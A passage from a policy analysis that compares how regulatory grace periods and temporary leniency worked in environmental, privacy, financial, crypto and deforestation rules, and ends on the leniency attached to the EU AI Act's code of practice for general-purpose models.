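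The greatest weakness is that lockdowns began at almost the same time as the relief and may have affected industrial counties differently from others. Factories that stayed open could have kept pollution higher there than in counties where most of the economy depended on offices and traffic. The method can't separate that effect from the effect of the relief. It also compares counties rather than plants, so it doesn't show which firms used the relief or whether those firms polluted more.

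Better evidence is hard to get because the relief also covered monitoring. *More Permission to Pollute*, an analysis of EPA's compliance database by the environmental data group EDGI, found a decline in both enforcement and compliance. But when a plant stops reporting, an outsider can't tell whether it also stopped controlling its pollution. India's loan relief hid bad loans in a similar way. A regulator that wants to know whether a grace period worked should therefore keep reporting duties in force and relax only the penalties for other breaches.

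### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What a firm had to do for leniency | End date | Threat behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit policy | Audit itself, report the breach and fix it | Usually 60 days for each breach, none for the policy | Normal penalties, and no leniency for repeated breaches | Fewer accidental releases at plants with clean records |
| 33/50 Program | Nothing, because members got no leniency | 1995 | Possible binding rules later | Disputed, and smaller without the banned chemicals |
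| Power plant exemption | Exist before the rule and avoid major modifications | None | Weak until the 1999 lawsuits | Later retirements and higher emissions |
| 2020 relief | Say that the pandemic had prevented compliance | August 31, 2020, set after the relief began | Suspended for routine breaches | More pollution in industrial counties |

The audit policy had the best result. It was the only arrangement that demanded something difficult in return for leniency and kept normal penalties for everyone else. Its success fits the theory that a regulator can be gentle if firms believe it will escalate. Four cases can't prove that theory, because the arrangements differ in all of these features at once and researchers judged them by different outcomes, from spills to county air quality.

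End dates don't distinguish the cases as clearly. The audit policy has no end date, yet it didn't create the dependence that the power plant exemption did. Under the policy, a firm gets leniency for one breach at a time, has a short deadline to fix it and can't claim leniency for a similar breach soon afterwards. The power plants received their exemption once and kept it for decades. An end date seems to matter most when a firm gets its leniency all at once, for belonging to a group, as the signatories of the EU code did.

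An end date also doesn't limit the harm done while the leniency lasts. If Persico and Johnson are right, pollution rose within weeks of the 2020 announcement, and the later return of enforcement couldn't undo the illnesses that followed. A frontier AI developer could likewise release a dangerous model during a lenient year. A grace period can reasonably cover paperwork and late reports, but a regulator would have a strong reason to exclude breaches that could cause serious harm, as the audit policy does.

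## Data protection compliance measured before and after the deadline

In the summer of 2016, the EU-US Privacy Shield offered American companies extra time to meet one of its hardest requirements, but only if they joined in its first two months. The European Commission made a similar offer to AI developers nine years later.

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Under the Privacy Shield, an American company could receive data from the EU if it certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could act against members that broke their promises.

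### Nine months for one requirement

The leniency applied to *onward transfer*, the passing of European data to another company, such as a cloud provider or an advertising service. Members needed contracts that limited what the recipient could do with the data. Companies that certified between August 1 and September 30, 2016 had up to nine months to bring their existing contracts into line. Under the official guidance quoted by Freshfields (2016), every other principle was binding as soon as a company certified. From October, companies needed the contracts in place before they joined (Morgan Lewis, 2016).

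A Commerce official told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the department offered the nine months because it expected this work to be complicated and slow. The leniency was therefore narrower than the EU's offer to AI companies, which covered full compliance with their duties under the AI Act.

### What brought companies in

More than 700 companies, or about 80 a week, certified under Privacy Shield in its first two months (Katzenstein, 2016, *As Grace Period Ends, Burst of Privacy Shield Applications May Decrease*). The scheme gained roughly 1,700 more over the following year, or 34 a week, so growth slowed after the grace period ended.

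The offer probably explains only part of that rush. Thousands of companies had used Safe Harbor, the Privacy Shield's predecessor, until the EU's highest court struck it down in October 2015. Many of them needed a replacement and might have joined early anyway. Kickbox, an email-verification service with 15 employees, told IAPP that some European customers had implied they would stop doing business with it if it didn't comply. VeraSafe, which sells privacy compliance services, did join early to use the nine months, because it was still gathering evidence about its subcontractors. But some of its clients held back when they saw what the scheme required of subcontractors, even though they could have had the extra time too.

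Most of the eventual members never received the leniency. By September 2019 the scheme had just over 5,000 companies, and the first 700 were about 14 percent of that. The others joined because members could receive European data without separate legal arrangements for as long as they stayed.

This may also explain why most members stayed, unlike the developer in the five-year example, which leaves after its lenient year. By August 2018, more than a year after the last nine-month period ended, only 38 members had withdrawn and 93 percent were renewing their certification. The Commission published no separate rate for early joiners, so they may have left at a higher rate than other members.

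### What the authorities checked

The Commission and the American authorities reviewed the scheme every year. The table shows what they had found by each of the first three reviews.

| Review | Companies certified | Renewal rate | Commerce's checks on members | New FTC cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | More than 2,400 | Not reported | Links to privacy policies | 3 |
| October 2018 | 3,858 | 93% | 100 companies, 21 with problems | 5 |
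| September 2019 | Just over 5,000 | 89% | 30 companies a month from April, about 28% with problems | 7 |

None of these checks covered the contracts that had received the extra time. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017) records that Commerce reminded early joiners of the nine-month deadline in June 2017, although it had already passed in May for companies that had certified in August 2016. Commerce could ask members for copies of their contract terms but had not done so. It had spent most of its effort on applications, which ten staff members reviewed and often sent back for corrections.

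Commerce began random checks the next year. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018), the problems it found were unanswered enquiries, privacy policies that were no longer online, and policies with missing information. All 21 companies fixed them after receiving a questionnaire. The checks covered only what an official could see from outside the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019) urged Commerce to start asking for contract summaries or samples, so more than two years after the deadline, the authorities still didn't know how many early joiners had met it. Project DISCO's *What Companies Do to Comply with Privacy Shield* reports an industry group's survey in which companies described amending contracts to meet the onward-transfer principle. The survey shows that some did the work, but it relies on the companies'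 own accounts.

All 15 FTC cases in the table involved companies that falsely claimed to be members after letting their certification lapse or never completing it. Such cases are easy to prove, since anyone can compare a company's website with the official list. WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019) counted 12 settlements in 2019 and attributed the increase to European complaints. The European Commission's *third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019) still criticised the FTC for doing too little about companies that broke the scheme's substantive rules.

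In January 2021, the FTC alleged that Flo Health, the developer of a fertility-tracking app, had told outside companies, including Facebook's analytics division, about users' pregnancies without limiting how they could use the information (FTC, 2021). Hunton's *FTC Settles with Fertility Tracking App Developer Regarding Health Data Disclosures* lists onward transfer among the principles Flo allegedly broke. Flo stopped sharing the data only after a news article in February 2019 led hundreds of users to complain, nearly two years before the FTC acted. The settlement carried no fine.

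An outside audit suggests that members mostly met the scheme's visible requirements. DataRep's *Privacy* (2020) examined the websites of 384 members and found that 96 percent had a privacy notice within two clicks of the home page, as the scheme required. Only 18 percent asked for consent to cookies in a way that met European law. Among companies without an office in the EU, fewer than 8 percent had appointed a European representative, a legal duty that the scheme didn't mention. DataRep sells such representation, and the audit tested compliance with European law rather than with the scheme's own principles. Still, the results are consistent with those of Commerce's checks, in that companies did best on the points that somebody checked.

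### How informal leniency lengthened

The Privacy Shield also developed an unannounced grace period. Members had to renew every year, and in 2018 Commerce assured the Commission that a late renewal would take at most 45 days. A year later it turned out that a company could take 30 days after the due date to apply, 45 more to finish, and another 30 after a warning letter, for a total of 105 days, or longer if officials were slow to notice.

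In August 2019 the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse found about 300 companies on the active list whose renewal dates had passed, including about 30 whose dates had passed in 2018. Commerce investigated and removed 119 companies from the list. Another 110 had already completed their renewals, and the rest were still renewing.

Each extra step made sense because Commerce wanted to keep companies in the scheme and under its rules. But an enforcement pyramid can lead to this kind of repeated delay when officials can always allow one more exchange. The Commission asked for a single 30-day limit and warned that the existing practice gave companies little reason to renew on time.

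### Safe Harbor, the scheme before it

Safe Harbor, a similar scheme with weaker checks, let American companies receive European data from 2000 to 2015 if they certified that they followed privacy principles. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consultancy Galexia, examined every entry on the scheme's list.

| Stage of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1,597 |
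| Current members | 1,109 |
| Current members that met basic requirements | 348 |
| Organisations falsely claiming membership | 206 |

The basic requirements covered only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and resolving disputes, yet fewer than a third of current members met them. Some failed because they had no accessible privacy policy, others because they named a dispute service that charged hundreds of dollars an hour. EU reviews had reported similar weaknesses in 2002 and 2004, and these remained six years after the first review.

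Some results later improved. Connolly (2013) told the European Parliament in *EU/US Safe Harbor* that more than 90 percent of members now had a public privacy policy. But more than 30 percent still didn't say who would resolve disputes, and the number of organisations falsely claiming membership had risen to 427. In 2009, the FTC had brought only six cases over false claims, all against small companies and without sanctions.

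The Privacy Shield had stricter entry checks than Safe Harbor. Commerce reviewed each company's privacy policy and confirmed that the company had registered with a dispute service. These checks probably improved compliance with those requirements more than the nine-month grace period did, since the grace period applied to contracts. Compliance under the two programs can't be compared precisely because the Galexia and DataRep audits used different tests, and privacy policies had become more common before Safe Harbor ended.

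Commerce could have tested the effect of the extra time more directly by requesting contracts from companies that joined in late September 2016 and from others that joined in October. Selection would still have affected the results, because companies that found the contracts difficult had the most reason to join in September. But the comparison would have shown whether the early joiners had caught up.

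### Two court rulings cut the test short

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in July 2020. The 2015 ruling led to stricter rules on onward transfer, so Safe Harbor's leniency ended because of a lawsuit, not because regulators followed a plan. According to DataRep, the court's main concern in the 2020 ruling was that American surveillance agencies could demand access to European data once it reached the United States.

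The 2020 ruling is therefore little evidence of whether companies had honoured the terms of the grace period. It also ended the scheme about three years after the last of the nine-month periods, before anyone could see whether Commerce would begin checking contracts. Some companies told the Commission in 2018 that doubts about the scheme's validity and stability, along with the onward-transfer rule, were reasons not to join or renew.

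*Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers* (2021) examined the privacy policies of 110 leading companies that received data from Android apps and found that 57 still cited the Privacy Shield as their legal basis after the court ruling. An outdated policy is weak evidence of how a company handles data.

### GDPR and a sudden change that faded

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave every organisation the same two years to prepare, from its adoption in spring 2016 until May 25, 2018. The transition can show when firms changed their conduct and whether the change lasted, but not whether leniency persuades firms to accept oversight, because the grace period applied automatically.

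*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, on more than 27,000 leading websites. These vendors often receive visitors' personal data, so a website can reduce its legal risk by using fewer of them. In the week after GDPR began to apply, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. By the end of 2018, the overall drop had disappeared.

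The abrupt fall suggests that many websites had left this part of the work until the deadline. The recovery may mean that they stopped worrying when no large fines followed. The first large fine, €50 million against Google in France, came only in January 2019. But some websites may have removed vendors as a precaution and lawfully restored them after obtaining better contracts or consent.

The reduction lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely, which favours the first explanation. Expected enforcement seems to have sustained the change there, while the deadline alone produced only a brief reduction.

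### French cookies and the fines that followed

GDPR required clear consent, but many websites still treated a visitor's continued browsing as permission to place cookies. In July 2019 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, said it would tolerate this practice until six months after it published its final recommendations. Two campaigning groups, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, challenged this grace period in France's highest administrative court. The court upheld the delay in October 2019, ruling that the regulator could decide how to use its enforcement powers.

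The CNIL published its recommendations in October 2020, set a compliance deadline of March 31, 2021, and kept to it. The grace period did not cover placing advertising cookies without consent or adequate information, and in December 2020, before the deadline, the CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for doing so. Other companies therefore had good reason to expect that it would enforce the new requirements too.

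After the deadline, the regulator sent formal notices to dozens of organisations whose websites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for the same fault. Google began offering a button to reject all cookies in Europe a few months later, starting with France. This was a year after the deadline, so the fine is a more likely cause than the deadline.

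The change seems to have gone beyond the companies the CNIL fined. By the CNIL's own count, the share of leading French websites that placed more than six third-party cookies fell from 24 to 12 percent between January 2021 and August 2022, and the share that placed none rose from 20 to 29 percent. These counts have no comparison group, and some browser makers were restricting third-party cookies at the time. They also span the deadline, the notices and the fines, so they can't show how much each contributed. Still, 15 months or more after the leniency ended, the practice it had tolerated had not returned to its old level, whereas the overall use of vendors did after GDPR.

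### California's cure notices

California began enforcing its privacy law in July 2020. At first, the state's attorney general had to give a business 30 days to fix a violation before seeking a penalty. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75 percent of the businesses that received a notice had complied within the 30 days. The rest still had time left or were under investigation.

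That is a high rate, but it describes only firms the state had already caught. Suppose 1,000 firms break the law and 100 of them receive notices. If 75 of those fix the breach, the attorney general can report a 75 percent success rate, even though 92.5 percent of the firms that broke the law have changed nothing. Measuring the law's effect would also require knowing how many firms complied before they received a notice.

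In 2019, before enforcement began, the office of Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, supported a bill to remove the right to cure, which it called a "free pass". The bill failed, but in November 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that, from January 2023, ended firms' guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation. Officials could still give a firm time to fix a violation, but they no longer had to warn it first.

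Most firms seem to have responded to the letter because it named them and set a date after which they could be penalized. The attorney general acted on the threat in at least one prominent case. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the attorney general alleged that it had failed to fix its violations within the 30 days.

### Britain's children's code

Britain's children's code sets 15 standards, including strong privacy settings by default, for online services that children are likely to use. It came into force in September 2020 with a one-year transition. *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year.

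Several of the best-known changes came just before the transition ended on September 2, 2021. In July, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for its youngest users. In August, YouTube began making teenagers' uploads private by default, and TikTok restricted night-time notifications to teenagers. The companies acted before the regulator had fined anyone under the code. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, but for conduct between 2018 and 2020, before the transition ended.

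The deadline therefore seems to have influenced these companies more than fines did, but its effect is hard to separate from that of public pressure. American legislators were also questioning the companies about children's safety in 2021, and several of the changes applied well beyond Britain. The leak of Facebook's internal research on teenagers can't explain most of the summer announcements, because it came after them.

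A count of announcements also gives a small menu change the same weight as a new default for millions of accounts. It can't show how many children benefited, because a child who gave a false age at sign-up could miss the new protections.

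## How temporary terms ended in treaties and phased laws

GDPR and Britain's children's code took effect on the dates lawmakers had set. Other temporary terms have ended early, years late or not at all. The table covers one treaty and four EU laws. The chemicals in the first three rows, CFCs, HCFCs and methyl bromide, damage the ozone layer.

| Temporary terms | Who got them | Promised end | Actual end | What replaced them |
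|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on CFCs | Developing countries with low use per person | 2010 | 2010 | A near-total ban |
| Delay on HCFCs | Developing countries | 2040 | Brought forward to 2030 | A ban, with a small allowance for repairs until 2040 |
| Exemptions for methyl bromide | Growers and food firms in developed countries | None, but yearly review | Almost all gone by the late 2010s | The ban that began in 2005 |
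| Free carbon allowances | Most EU power plants | 2013 | 2013 | Auctions |
| Free carbon allowances | EU industry | 2027 | Still running, with 2034 in law for some sectors and 2038 proposed | A charge on imports, for those sectors |
| Exemption from clearing derivatives | EU pension funds | August 2015 | June 2023 | Compulsory clearing |
| Operating without an EU licence | Existing crypto firms | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | A licence or closure |
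| Time before the deforestation law applies | Large and medium companies | December 30, 2024 | Due December 30, 2026 | A simplified law |

Letters, drafts and amendments are dated, so case histories like these can show how a deadline moved and who asked for the move, but not what would have happened without the leniency. If the ozone treaty had given developing countries no extra time, it might have had fewer members, or the same members and less pollution. These cases are also well known partly because they went unusually well or badly, so the share of deadlines that were kept is weak evidence about grace periods in general.

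The histories suggest that dates held mostly when firms or countries could meet them by their own efforts or with money that others had promised them. The dates that slipped depended on something that someone else had to supply, such as a carbon price in other countries or a working government database.

### The Montreal Protocol's extra decade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts CFCs, which manufacturers had used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. The treaty text, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, entitles developing countries to delay compliance by ten years. The delay was up to fifteen years for some chemicals, and only countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year qualified, according to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*. Developed countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 and developing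 countries by 2010.

The delay included interim deadlines. From 1999, developing countries had to hold their CFC use at or below its average for 1995 to 1997. They had to bring it 50 percent below that average by 2005 and 85 percent below by 2007. Members also reported their production and consumption every year, so others could see that a country was falling behind long before 2010.

The ten-year delay in the 1987 text was not enough to bring in China and India, the countries that mattered most. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 1997 the fund had allocated more than $500 million, and its projects had eliminated about 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, well ahead of target, according to UNEP's *Ten years of the Protocol* (1997).

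The *1987 Montreal Protocol* also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, except those that could show they were following the rules anyway. A country that imported its CFCs would therefore lose suppliers by staying out, and would lose more as other countries joined. Barrett doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible in a climate treaty, but this ban covered a small group of chemicals and cost the members little. It took effect in stages from 1990, around the time the fund was set up, so the dates on which countries joined can't separate the ban's effect from the fund's.

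The treaty treated Russia as a developed country and gave it no extra time, so Russia is a rough test of what money does without a delay. It missed the 1996 deadline and stopped making CFCs in 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close the factories. This is only one case, and an unusual one because Russia's economy had collapsed in the meantime, but like the Chinese and Indian record, it suggests that money did more than the delay.

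The 2010 deadline held. According to the record of a meeting of the treaty's compliance committee, published by UNEP, trends suggested that every member would meet it, and every country in the UN system had ratified the treaty. Members have since eliminated nearly 99 percent of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals. They also made the treaty stricter, replacing its original 50 percent cut in CFCs with a ban within three years, helped by chemical companies that had substitutes to sell.

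Developing countries even gave up some of their extra time. They originally had until 2040 to phase out HCFCs, the weaker ozone-destroying chemicals that replaced CFCs in many products. Shende and Zaelke's *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* describes the 2007 agreement to go faster. Developing countries accepted cuts of 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, with a phase-out in 2030. In return, developed countries agreed that the fund would have enough money to pay for the faster phase-out.

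#### Illegal CFC-11 after the deadline

China closed its legal CFC factories in 2007, ahead of schedule. But in 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

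The fund had already paid for China's foam industry to switch, and firms had more than a decade to do so. A longer grace period would only have postponed the breach. Chinese authorities then inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

The members' reports could not have revealed the breach, since firms that broke the law didn't report it. Scientists found it because they could measure CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission.

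#### Exemptions that growers had to justify every year

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses" that had no practical alternative. Governments nominated these uses, a technical committee reviewed them, and the treaty's members decided how much to allow for each year.

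American growers lobbied hard for exemptions. The members allowed about 16,000 tonnes for 2005, more than a quarter of what developed countries had used in 1991. But the growers needed new evidence for each request, and that evidence became harder to find as alternatives spread. By the mid-2010s the total allowed was a few hundred tonnes, and the United States made no requests for use after 2016.

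The treaty sets no annual limit on the methyl bromide that exporters and port authorities use to kill pests in traded goods, and it requires no yearly request for that use. The exemption that had to be renewed on evidence shrank, but this one has not, and it still covers roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Alternatives may be harder to find for treating traded goods, so the review may not be the only reason for the difference.

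### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

Companies in the EU's emissions trading system must hold one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At first, governments gave most allowances away. Since 2013 most power plants have had to buy theirs at auction, although lower-income member states could still give some to plants that modernised. Power companies had few arguments against auctioning because they faced few competitors from outside Europe and had made large windfall profits by charging customers for allowances they had received free.

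Industry had a better argument, because a steelmaker that pays for carbon competes with foreign mills that don't, and might move production abroad, a problem called *carbon leakage*. A 2009 law planned to cut the share of allowances that industry got free from 80 percent in 2013 to 30 percent in 2020 and zero in 2027. But sectors at risk of leakage could receive up to 100 percent free, and the list of these sectors covered nearly all industrial emissions, so the phase-out applied to very little of industry.

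The next revision kept free allowances until 2030, and in it the European Union (2018) stated that avoiding leakage "justifies temporarily postponing full auctioning". In the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the heading of the article on free allowances begins with "Transitional". Free allowances since 2013 have been worth about €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion the system has raised.

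In 2023 lawmakers tried to remove the reason for the leniency by introducing a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. As the charge rises between 2026 and 2034, free allowances for those sectors fall to zero. However, the charge protects producers only on sales within the EU, so a European steelmaker selling abroad still competes with mills that pay nothing for carbon. Agence Europe, a news service, reported that the lawmakers' deal required the Commission to study the risk of leakage and, if necessary, propose changes in 2025.

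#### What the 2026 review would change

In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving the end date to 2038. Starting in 2028, the plan would return 15 percent of the allowances that the current schedule takes away, according to ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets. Sectors without the import charge would also remain eligible for free allowances until 2038. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that industry had argued for a more gradual transition. In a paper published by the Council of the EU, Austria asked for free allowances beyond 2034 and a flatter phase-out from 2028, and the proposal would grant both. Climate groups took the opposing side, according to S&P Global's *Europe's carbon market reckoning arrives as industry sounds alarm* (2026).

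The proposal would also attach a condition to the leniency given to all companies at risk of carbon leakage. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), from 2031 a company would have to invest an amount equal to the full value of its free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU.

Free allowances change who pays for carbon more than they change total emissions, because the number of allowances is capped and a company that cuts its emissions can sell its spare allowances. But the proposal would also loosen the cap, which would reach zero around 2040 at the current rate of reduction. The Commission wants to slow the annual reduction from 4.4 percent at the end of this decade to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, so that companies would still receive allowances in the 2040s. It argues that the current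 rate is unrealistic and goes further than EU climate law requires.

None of this was law by early December 2026. Delépine reported in Agence Europe that the Commission hoped for a decision in the first quarter of 2027. In November, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a smaller measure that would give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free allowances between 2026 and 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). On December 1, they reached a provisional deal to strengthen the import charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). If that makes the charge more effective, industry will have a weaker case for another extension.

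The two halves of the system are worth comparing because the same law gave free allowances to both kinds of company but ended them for only one. Emissions in the system have fallen by more than half since 2005, mostly in the power sector. But governments were also subsidising wind and solar power, so auctions can explain only part of the drop.

### Pension funds and a solution that never came

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU required firms to pass standard derivatives trades through a *clearing house*, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Pension funds use derivatives to protect against changes in interest rates. Clearing houses wanted daily payments in cash, but the funds held mostly bonds and shares. To comply, the funds would have had to keep more cash and so earn less for pensioners.

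The 2012 law therefore exempted pension funds until August 2015, to give clearing houses time to find a way to accept bonds. The Commission could extend the exemption if they hadn't found one, and it did so twice, to 2017 and then 2018. The exemption lapsed in August 2018 because a new law wasn't ready. In the meantime, ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, used forbearance, asking national regulators not to prioritize enforcement against pension funds. The new law revived the exemption in 2019, and two more extensions took it to June 2023.

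The exemption depended on an observable event, as Kydland and Prescott allowed, but it didn't end on time because nobody had a duty to bring the event about. Clearing houses had little to gain from accepting bonds, and the funds were better off as long as the clearing houses didn't. The expected solution never arrived, but the exemption ended anyway, after many large funds had begun clearing some trades voluntarily and had found other ways to raise cash.

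The delay reflected a real risk as well as lobbying. In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds quickly to meet demands for cash collateral, and the Bank of England had to step in to calm the market. Britain had inherited the same exemption when it left the EU. It kept extending the exemption and in 2025 decided to remove the end date, whereas the EU's exemption ended.

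### Crypto firms and a deadline that held

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires companies that trade or hold cryptocurrency for customers to have a licence. Firms operating legally before December 30, 2024 could continue until July 1, 2026, or until a regulator decided on their application, according to Digital Watch's *Unlicensed crypto exchanges to be barred from EU under MiCA rules*. Member states could set an earlier date.

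Companies asked for longer transitional periods in EMA's *Joint industry letter to ESMA and EU Commission on Authorisation Process*, co-signed by a trade association for electronic money firms, but regulators refused. Spain's regulator would grant no extensions or waivers, according to Reuters' *Spain markets watchdog rules out extension for EU crypto licence deadline*. In April, ESMA's *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026) told unlicensed firms to carry out their closure plans by July 1. In June, ESMA (2026) told them to stop taking new customers at once, even in countries that had not yet adapted their own laws.

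The number of licensed firms rose quickly near the end. The law firm Hogan Lovells counted 194 in May 2026. TRM Labs' *EU VASPs After MiCA* counted 281 on July 1, or 21 percent of the 1,343 firms it could see operating. The other 1,062 had to close, restructure or move their customers to a licensed firm. By industry estimates, more than 3,000 firms were registered before MiCA, which would make the licensed share less than 10 percent, but many of those firms existed only on paper. Poland's register listed over 1,800, and TRM Labs found 241 of them operating.

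Participation looks very different when weighted by trading volume. Licensed exchanges already handled about 83 percent of European volume in June 2026, according to figures from the research firm Kaiko in The Block's *Europe's MiCA crypto regime is fully in force* (2026). The largest exchange without a license was Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange, which withdrew its application in Greece a week before the deadline. The deadline was easier to enforce because powerful companies such as Kraken and Coinbase had gone through licensing and wanted it to hold, since they stood to gain customers from rivals that hadn't.

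Among the firms TRM Labs rated, 12 percent of the unlicensed ones were high or severe risks, compared with 2 percent of the licensed ones. TRM Labs sells such ratings. The gap is partly a selection effect, since regulators may have turned risky firms away or those firms may never have applied. Either would help customers, but neither shows that any firm improved its conduct during the transition.

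Ending the leniency also caused problems. An industry executive told The Block that some sound companies missed the deadline because licensing was slow. Cyprus Mail's *Licence, logo or lookalike?* (2026) reported that the closures gave fraudsters a convincing new way to target investors.

Some leniency continued under a related law, which can also require firms that transfer certain digital tokens to hold a payments licence. The European Banking Authority had delayed that requirement for nine months. It then advised regulators to let firms continue after March 2, 2026 only if they met certain conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *March 2026 marks new test for crypto services under EU regulation*. More than 100 firms had approached regulators by then. The Commission opened a consultation in May 2026 on whether to amend MiCA, so the date has held but the rule's content could still change.

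### The deforestation law's moving start

The EU's deforestation law requires companies that sell goods such as coffee, cocoa, palm oil and timber to show that nobody cleared forest recently to produce them. Lawmakers adopted it in 2023 and gave large and medium companies until December 30, 2024 to comply. They postponed that deadline by a year after trading partners and industries complained that they weren't ready.

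In October 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the new date but giving large and medium companies a six-month grace period, because it worried that the database in which companies must file their declarations would not cope. Parliament and the governments instead dropped the grace period and postponed the law for everyone by another year (Baker McKenzie, 2025). They acted on concerns about the database and about whether companies and authorities were ready, according to Pulpapernews' *EU Council and Parliament reach a deal on EUDR*.

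Regulators would have learned more from a grace period, because companies would have had to file their declarations and officials could have seen which firms were unprepared and whether the database worked. A postponement requires no filings and does not reward companies that had prepared. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that opposed the second delay. Licensed crypto exchanges had also wanted their deadline to hold, but the deforestation law's supporters faced governments that wanted the delay, and the Commission itself had doubts about the database.

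The delays also gave opponents time to change the law. The December 2025 amendment removed printed products such as books and newspapers and ordered a review by April 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Small producers now need to file only one simple declaration. ESG Today's *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Simplify, Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law* noted that the review would come before the law applied and could lead to further changes. So lawmakers were revising the rule without evidence of how it worked in practice.

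The Commission's May 2026 review kept the December date. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026* put the fall in compliance costs at 75 percent. At least part of this saving comes from the rule requiring less, whereas in the five-year example preparation made compliance cheaper.

In July the Commission adopted measures on which products the EU's Deforestation Regulation covers, according to *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (EUbusiness, 2026). By September, exporters expected no further delay, judging by the title of *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026). In early December the law was still due to apply to large and medium companies on December 30, 2026, and to most smaller ones on June 30, 2027. Both dates are two years later than the original ones. The EU has similarly postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

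## The EU code of practice for AI models, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2025, unlike the EU's deforestation law, which lawmakers postponed. The rules came with three kinds of leniency, only one of which depended on signing the code of practice.

The rules cover models that can generate language and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code sets out specific measures for meeting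 these duties in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The think tank interface called it "more or less a manual for compliance", because it also shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

### Three kinds of leniency

| Leniency | Who gets it | What it does | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year without enforcement | Every provider | The duties apply, but the Commission can't fine anyone for breaching them | August 2, 2026 |
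| Extra time for existing models | Every provider with a model on the market before August 2, 2025 | The provider has longer to make that model comply | August 2, 2027 |
| Good-faith treatment | Signatories | The AI Office tolerates incomplete implementation of the code | August 2026, according to press reports |

Legislators wrote the year without enforcement into the Act, and during that year the Commission also couldn't compel companies to hand over information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that information requests would become mandatory only in August 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

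The extra time for existing models matters less as companies replace them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable a year earlier for new models than for existing ones. A developer that released a new model in late 2025 therefore got the longer period only for its older models.

The Commission promised that for one year it would treat signatories' incomplete compliance as good faith and not punish it. It had no power to punish any developer during that year. Meta, which refused to sign, also faced no fines, so this part of the offer gave developers little reason to join.

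The promise could still have been useful to companies that signed, because only signatories could cite it if the Commission later examined conduct from the first year. Signatories could also expect more help. In a Commission statement reproduced by EUbusiness, the AI Office said it would work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, though this wording didn't exclude other providers.

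### Two wordings of the promise

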